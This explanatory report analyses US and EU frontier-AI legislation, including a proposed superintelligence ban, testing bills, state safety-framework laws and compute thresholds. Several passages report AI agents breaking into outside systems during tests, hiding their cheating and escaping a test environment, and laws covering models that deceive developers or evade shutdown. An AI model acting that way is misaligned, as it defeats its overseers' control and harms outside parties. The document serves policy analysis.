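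After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, which would have cabinet rank and a board of scientific advisers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. This would create the permit requirement that US law lacks for AI training. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could inspect powerful models before release and order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

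### What counts as superintelligence

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar issued on September 3, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. Their September 23 release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, defines it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", and the definition no longer mentions modification.

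To see the difference, suppose that a court divided human thinking into 100 kinds of task and compared each system with a skilled professional.

| System | September 3 wording | September 23 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Equals professionals at 45 tasks, worse at the rest | Probably caught | Not caught |
| Equals professionals at 95 tasks, better at none | Caught | Not caught |
| Better than professionals at 60 tasks, much worse at 40 | Caught | Caught |
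| Equals professionals at 20 tasks, but brief further training would raise this to 60 | Probably caught | Not caught |

The earlier wording would have banned much of what people call artificial general intelligence, which Roll Call describes as AI that could equal human reasoning. The first half of the later definition would not ban building a system that matches people at everything, as long as it doesn't surpass them at anything. This change is a large concession to the industry and brings the definition closer to the ordinary meaning of superintelligence.

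Neither wording specifies which humans to use for comparison. A model might summarize contracts better than the average adult but worse than an experienced lawyer, so the choice could decide whether its developer had broken the law. The count of domains is just as uncertain, because the majority may change depending on whether a regulator treats medicine as one domain or each of its branches as a separate one. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises a similar difficulty, which is that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities become unacceptable. This uncertainty is more serious when the penalty is prison, and it could also give a defendant a constitutional argument.

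The other half of the definition covers AI with "sufficient capabilities" to disempower humanity. In the September 3 summary this included "overthrowing or undermining" the US government, but the later release mentions only overthrowing it. The later wording might therefore exclude a system that writes very persuasive propaganda, if it could weaken a government but not remove it. Under either version, a system can be covered without having attempted anything. That makes sense for a law meant to prevent a disaster, but it makes testing difficult, because developers can't safely let a system try to seize power to find out whether it could.

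Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. This adds to the confusion, because federal officials would then use almost the same term for all AI that the bill uses for the AI it prohibits.

### Precursors and prohibited acts

The ban extends to systems with what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's list of these includes the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions. An article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* ("Democrats plan bill to ban super AI permanently"), also lists evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement.

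These characteristics may have a more immediate effect than the ban on superintelligence itself, because existing systems show some of them. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also tried to hide their cheating. A regulator could treat the break-ins as cyberattacks and the concealment as deception. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Tom's Guide says it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but both statements could be true even if the ban covered the most capable models on the market.

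Roll Call describes a ban on systems with precursor characteristics, whereas The Standard and Tom's Guide describe restrictions. In their summary, Sanders and Casar task the new department with supervising the "removal" of dangerous capabilities and the "destruction" of superintelligence. If removal is enough for a precursor, a company could keep its model after training the capability out of it; otherwise, it would lose the model.

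The list of prohibited acts also affects who could be liable. Tom's Guide lists developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligence. HK01 adds possessing and funding it, and the ban on funding would make an investor in a prohibited project liable along with the engineers.

### Who would go to prison

Individuals could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide reports that these penalties apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people acting without a company, if they break the law recklessly. In US criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the person wanted to build superintelligence. A research director would risk conviction if she approved a training run after her evaluators had warned that the model might become superintelligent. She would probably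 not be convicted if careful tests had wrongly shown that the model was weak.

Employees who don't make decisions would instead face a ten-year ban from working in the AI industry, according to HK01. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide.

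The reports require proof of recklessness only for fines and prison. If the sanctions on companies and ordinary employees require no proof of a guilty state of mind, a company could be dissolved over an honest testing error while its director avoided prison. Legislators often accept liability without fault for modest fines, but such liability is harder to defend when the penalty is dissolution.

Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes this comparison to press coverage, but it comes from the sponsors' summary. The comparison is reasonable if the two technologies could do similar harm. But an AI developer, unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, may learn only after training that a model is illegal.

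### Testing as a condition of release

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had proposed a milder requirement a year earlier. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program within 90 days. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors for the bill, a Connecticut Democrat and a Tennessee Republican. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill.

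A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in commerce, including someone who takes steps to start training it. This definition helps with a problem the 2023 letter left open, because a prosecutor wouldn't have to choose between the parent company that owns a model and the subsidiary that wrote its code. Each developer would have to take part in the program and supply, on request, the system's code, training data and weights (its parameters). A developer that refused could not deploy the system.

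Deploying a system means giving anyone outside the developer's custody access to it, such as by selling, releasing or open-sourcing it. A company that used a model only internally would not violate the deployment ban, even though such a model can affect outsiders. During a test, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. The duty to take part still applies to internal models, because it begins when the developer takes steps to start training.

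The program would run classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to get around a model's safeguards, and would give each developer a formal report. The bill would require developers to take part but sets no passing grade, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model the day after receiving an alarming report. Hawley says the purpose is to give Congress data for later decisions. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent oversight system and suggest standards and licensing requirements. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

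Anyone who broke either duty would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The text sets no maximum and doesn't require proof of intent or recklessness. A company that expected to earn far more than $1 million a day from a new model could treat the minimum as a business expense, although it couldn't be sure that a court would impose only the minimum.

The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill doesn't explain how a developer could comply during the 90 days when the department is setting up the program, so a strict reading would block every covered release until the program opened.

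### The case for a ban and the objections

Sanders and Casar argue that the companies have already accepted the principle behind their bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office in September, quotes promises by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to "pause the scaling" of its models if the technology advanced faster than their safeguards. The sponsors complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises, and that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry".

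The bill would go further than enforcing those promises, in which each company said it would stop if its own safeguards proved inadequate. The pause would apply to every developer above the compute threshold, including any with good safeguards. Supporters can answer that nobody outside the companies can yet tell which safeguards are good, and that the department has to exist before it can check.

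The permanent ban also goes further than the 2025 statement on superintelligence, because it has no exit condition. Landes points out that Congress would have to pass another law to reverse it. According to TechRadar, OpenAI has described a gradual approach in which limits on intelligence rise as safety techniques improve. A permanent ban makes sense to people who think that no technique will ever be good enough, or that the companies would always claim success too early, but people who expect the safety problem to be solvable have reason to prefer an exit condition.

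Some AI company employees support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on the outcome. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking only for himself, expects an existential catastrophe on the current path and called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The phrase suggests a long but not necessarily permanent ban.

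The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern, did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with "taking superintelligence seriously" but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal on AI. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. They argue that if US developers stop and Chinese developers continue, the pause could give China the lead without preventing anything.

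The sponsors reply that the bill directs the new department and the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence. They also want to use export controls to stop its development abroad. This only partly meets the objection, because the pause would start at once and an agreement might take years or never come. Trump's claim that the United States leads China "by a lot" gives supporters a better argument. If he is right, a short pause would do less harm than opponents fear. But the bill doesn't limit how long the department may take, and the United States might lose its lead during a three-year pause even if it could keep it through a six-month one.

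Trump objects to mandatory limits in general. He told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. The Sanders and Casar bill would introduce that kind of licensing through its charter and approval requirements.

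### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers on November 3. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the House bill, called for a pause, regulation and a superintelligence ban to top the party's agenda "on day 1". Both versions of the bill were still in committee then. The Senate version was in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which had also received the bills on data centers and federal testing.

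All three bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. Sanders said in December that he intended to revive the superintelligence ban in the new Congress, according to TechRadar. Democratic control would make a committee hearing more likely, but passing the ban would be much harder than getting a hearing. Opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 of 100 votes, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto. The sponsors would also have to compete with more moderate plans, such as Amodei's November outline.

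Local votes on data centers may help S. 4214 more than they help the superintelligence ban. Landes reports that about 45 ballot measures on data centers appeared across the country in November, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and pressure on infrastructure, which overlap with the conditions in S. 4214. Their votes are weak evidence of support for criminal limits on AI research.

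A3356, a bill in the New York State Legislature, would add an article on "advanced artificial intelligence systems" to the state's technology law. The article would give powers and duties to a state department and its secretary. In that respect, the bill resembles the federal plan for a Department of Artificial Intelligence more than the ban on superintelligence.

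## What do the frontier AI laws already passed require?

The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws on frontier AI that are much milder than the Sanders and Casar bill. These laws require developers to write down how they manage severe risks, follow what they wrote, and report certain facts to officials or the public. California has also passed two laws about the auditors who could check this work.

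The state laws follow the same "core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition excludes a gradual loss of human control through many small events.

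| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Write and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through a voluntary code |
| Report on each new model | By the day of release | By the day of release | By the day of release | To the EU's AI Office, under the code |
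| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Not in this act | Yes | Through a general EU directive |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | Yes | No |

### Frameworks and release reports

The other state duties build on a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full California act, which requires a large frontier developer (one with high revenue as well as a frontier model) to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. The topics include how the company sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its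 models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

California's law requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these topics. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A New York official could use that wording to reject a vague framework that California might have to accept.

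Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially changed version of an old one. The basic report need only give a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires these summaries to be machine-readable.

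The developer can publish this report the day it releases the model, so the public may have no time to object. No state official has to approve the report. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

The laws do not count using a model inside the company as deployment, so internal use does not require a public report. Large developers must instead send a state office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office, while in New York the office has to agree. The summaries cover risks that Hawley's ban on unapproved deployment would miss, but officials learn only what the company itself has assessed.

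### Incidents

All three states define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

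California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has happened. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to report it to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

These deadlines don't start until the developer is aware of the problem. If a developer took nearly two weeks to notice, as Sanders and Casar say OpenAI did in July 2026, a report could reach California about four weeks after the event and New York about 17 days after.

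It is unclear whether the July break-ins were reportable. They caused no reported injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so the case would depend on the item about deception. The agents reportedly tried to hide their cheating during a test of hacking skills, not a test meant to provoke deception. But OpenAI could argue that the episode did not show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

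The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have covered such a case more easily. Its reportable incidents included the escape of model weights, unauthorized use of a model and a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", according to the National Law Review. An agent that breaks out of a locked test environment fits the last of these well, though the developer would have had to report it only if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, someone could steal a frontier model's weights without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody was hurt and no catastrophic risk materialized.

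### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a violation of the state's act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, among others. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

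In California, an employee who sues has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal or other punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This demanding standard makes the protection more useful than a ban on retaliation alone.

However, both states limit this protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a training team who noticed that colleagues had skipped a safety test might not qualify, and would then have to rely on general whistleblower law. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

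### Audits

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require on-site review and restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must say whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

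The company chooses and pays the auditor. To protect the auditor's independence, Illinois forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the result. How this would apply to a relationship like the one between Anthropic and its evaluator Accenture is unclear. Payment for the audit is lawful, but a regulator might treat a much larger commercial contract as a financial interest.

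The audit is also limited to whether the company met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. A company that follows a weak framework could therefore get a clean report on a dangerous model.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 lets auditors apply for a state designation as "independent verification organizations". According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing a designation.

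California's SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to undergo an audit or hire a third-party assessment organization. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the act as a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party assessment. The act's main practical use may be in Illinois, where developers will need auditors with proven competence and could look for them on a California list.

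### How a promise becomes a duty

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a claim that it had misled customers. Under SB 53, failing to comply with the framework is itself a violation, and the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the developer skips the test. The attorney general could prove a violation with the published framework and evidence that the test never took place, without showing that the model was dangerous or that anyone relied on the promise.

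The legislature decided which topics the framework must cover, but the company writes the content. It decides where to set its capability thresholds and how strong its safeguards should be, and it can revise the framework later. If the change is material, a California developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't need anyone's approval.

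The text does not clearly require a company to publish a change before acting on it. A developer could drop a promise on March 1, act against it on March 2 and publish the change on March 30. The attorney general could respond that the developer must comply with its published framework, so the old version remains binding until the new one is online. That seems the better reading, because otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach by claiming that it had already changed its policy internally. A drafter could settle this by specifying that changes take effect only some weeks after publication.

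This arrangement also penalizes clear promises. Suppose one developer promises to stop training any model that passes a certain hacking test, while its competitor promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both companies' models pass the test and both companies keep training them, only the first company has clearly broken the law, so a careful company lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. The ban on materially false or misleading statements doesn't solve this, since a vague promise need not be false.

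Supporters can reasonably answer that a duty to publish and comply makes it harder to abandon a policy quietly, and lets competitors, journalists and employees compare what companies promise. Legislators noted in SB 53's findings that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently enough to protect the public. Legislators also avoided fixing technical thresholds that might soon be out of date. Unlike NIH in 1976, California made revision easy, but it left the revising to the companies that the rules are supposed to restrain.

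### The European rules

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. Article 53 mostly requires documentation. Providers must keep technical records for the European Commission's AI Office and give information to companies that build products on their models. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content.

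Article 55 adds four duties for providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

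The Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, gives providers a way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, but those that don't sign must show compliance by other adequate means. The code's safety chapter resembles the American template. Signatories write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

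Unlike the state laws, the EU act also requires companies to mitigate systemic risks under Article 55, however much risk their own frameworks allow. If a developer changed its framework to tolerate more risk, California would require it to follow only the weaker version, but the European Commission could still decide that it hadn't met its Article 55 duty.

### How stronger duties disappeared

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to describe in a written safety protocol when it would use this power, but the bill let the developer choose those conditions.

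A second provision barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems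 could do, and he asked a group of experts to help develop them.

Exactly one year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts with the "stricter version" he had vetoed. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 selects models by the scale of their training, so his first objection applies to it too. The duties changed most. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, release ban or audit. In the act's findings, legislators praised the principles recommended by the state's expert working group, and they declared that they intended to increase transparency. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom called the act a blueprint for other states.

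New York soon followed the blueprint. The RAISE Act, as passed by legislators in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that California's wording replaced much of the text, but some of New York's provisions survived.

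The amendment removed the release ban but kept the 72-hour deadline. It also moved the start date from March 2026, 90 days after the governor signed the act, to January 1, 2027.

Developers fairly objected that the release ban gave them no number to check when deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable", and that a court might later decide they had judged wrongly. Supporters could reply that negligence law has always worked this way and that a developer able to build a frontier model can also commission a risk assessment. The state acts leave ordinary negligence law in place, so people harmed by a careless release can still sue. But they can normally sue only after the injury, whereas the ban would have made the release itself illegal.

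SB 813 lost a different kind of provision, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certification from those that failed their requirements. If a certified model later injured someone, courts would have presumed its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise.

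A later version replaced these bodies with a state AI safety commission. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a plan for the commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more advanced one for safety. The final act has neither the commission nor the presumption. A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, but the audit doesn't decide the case. This protects injured people from a lenient certifier but gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

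### Does any of these laws require a developer to stop training?

None of these laws specifies a dangerous capability or level of risk at which training must stop. SB 1047 would not have done so either, since its ban on using dangerous models exempted training and evaluation. A developer could still have to stop in three situations.

The most literal requirement to pause applies to developers that haven't completed a filing. From January 1, 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the administrative costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about safety. A developer that failed to file would have to stop training in the state until it had filed and paid. Legislators could later add safety conditions, which would make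 the filing more like a permit, something US federal law lacks.

A company's own framework can also create a duty to stop. If a company promises in its framework to halt training when a model reaches some threshold, training the model past that threshold is a violation in California. New York will apply the same rule from 2027 and Illinois from 2028. But none of the ten topics a framework must cover is when to stop training. The closest is how a developer reviews risks before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer can leave out any promise to halt, or remove one before a model gets close to the threshold.

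The EU code comes closest to a general rule. Its signatories commit to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, signatories must take measures to bring them to an acceptable level before proceeding, which could mean pausing training. But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to judge whether a model meets them. The commitment doesn't bind companies that haven't signed, although Article 55 still requires them to mitigate systemic risks.

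### First evidence on compliance

SB 53 is the only one of the three state template laws that was in force during 2026, and there is little official evidence on it. By January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must report on whistleblowers. Both reports will contain only anonymous, combined information. The individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to find out whether OpenAI reported the July break-ins. New York's first such yearly report is due in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029.

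In an early dispute over the duty to follow a framework, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but it acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

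A campaign group's accusation does not prove a violation, but the dispute shows how much can depend on the company's own wording. Courts usually read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would help the state. But when a law imposes penalties, courts often give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. SB 53 does not specify which approach applies to an unclear framework. If ambiguity protects developers, they have more reason to write vague promises.

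OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of Europe's code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. These signatures are the clearest early evidence from Europe, and they show that most leading developers were willing to accept the commitments on paper. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop a valuable training run, because each signatory still decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

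## Which systems and companies should a law cover?

A law that imposes duties on AI developers has to define which systems and companies it covers. California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year so that the definitions keep up with the most advanced AI. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the act will apply to them, how easily they can determine this, and whether outsiders can verify it. These aims are hard to combine because a developer can calculate a model's compute in advance but not the abilities that legislators care about.

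### Ways to define a covered system

Most frontier AI laws select models by training compute. A law could also select them by an official list, by what people use them for, or by tested capability, as the superintelligence ban in S. 5493 would.

The clearest way for a law to define what it covers is to list it by name. The officials who paused gain-of-function research in 2014 named three viruses, so any laboratory knew whether it worked on one of them. A list of AI models would go out of date faster than a list of viruses, because developers replace their leading models within months. It also couldn't include a model that nobody has built yet, so an AI law that relied on a list would need to give an official the power to add names.

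Definitions based on use suit harms that arise when someone applies AI to a particular decision, such as hiring or lending, but they can apply very widely. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) discusses a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI decisions with a material effect on access to jobs and services. An employer might have needed one just for advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such definitions are also poorly suited to a pause on training. If a model learns during training to deceive people, the danger exists before it has any users, and later users have little chance of detecting it.

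The EU AI Act combines several methods. Under Article 51, which Prighter reproduces, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, though INNOQ's online edition of the act explains that providers may rebut this presumption. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must therefore show that it lacks such capabilities, while the Commission has to make the case for including a model that falls below it.

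California's and New York's acts define a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. This is the only threshold, so a developer can't exempt a model by proving that it is weak, and officials can't add a dangerous model whose training took only 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

Neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ is a known danger point. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, nothing in the machine learning literature suggests that models above 10²⁶ are particularly likely to be catastrophic. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, also used 10²⁶, and most of its supporters defended that number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

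### A worked calculation

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token shows how the thresholds apply in practice. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold but just over a third of California's. Digital Magazin's *Neu* reports that RTR, the Austrian regulator, puts a real model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, at a similar level, about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

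The guidelines on general-purpose models that the European Commission (2025) published in July of that year list two approaches to counting operations, one based on the model's architecture and one based on the hardware. The rule of thumb is a simple version of the first. The second multiplies the number of chips by their actual speed and running time. For example, 16,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second perform a total of 6.4 × 10¹⁸ per second and reach 3.6 × 10²⁵ in about 65 days. An inspector who knew how many chips a company had used, and for how long, could make this estimate without seeing the model.

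The harder problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose that better data and methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold every year. After two years, a developer could match the model above with 3.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 9, or 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and neither threshold would catch the new model. The result depends on the assumed rate:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Above the EU threshold after two years? |
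|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 2 times | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ | No |

At the threefold rate, developers could match the model's abilities using less training compute than the EU threshold after about 14 months. A threshold ten times lower would cover a given ability for only about 25 months longer, so legislators can't solve the problem by setting a low threshold once.

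### What counts toward the total

SB 53 and the RAISE Act add up the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and its developer's software rewards good results.) This rule has become more important. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, the usual view was that pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, took about 99 percent of the total compute. By July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were reporting estimates from industry observers that the later stages took 10 to 20 percent.

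Some of the work around a training run is harder to classify. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on its main run, another 8 × 10²⁴ to generate training data with an older model, and 5 × 10²⁴ to repeat work lost in a crash. California's law doesn't cover the model if only the main run counts, but does if everything counts, because the total is then 1.03 × 10²⁶. The act doesn't mention synthetic data or repeated work, so California and New York could interpret identical wording differently. A developer near the threshold also has a reason to choose the counting method that keeps it below.

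Continual learning would make this worse. If a model keeps learning from its users after release, a regulator might have to count all the compute used to run it. Any popular model would then eventually pass the threshold, however weak it was. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a case in which a covered model invents a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a successor with compute below the threshold. A legislator would have to decide whether the law covers the successor too, and whether the answer changes if human researchers contributed half the ideas.

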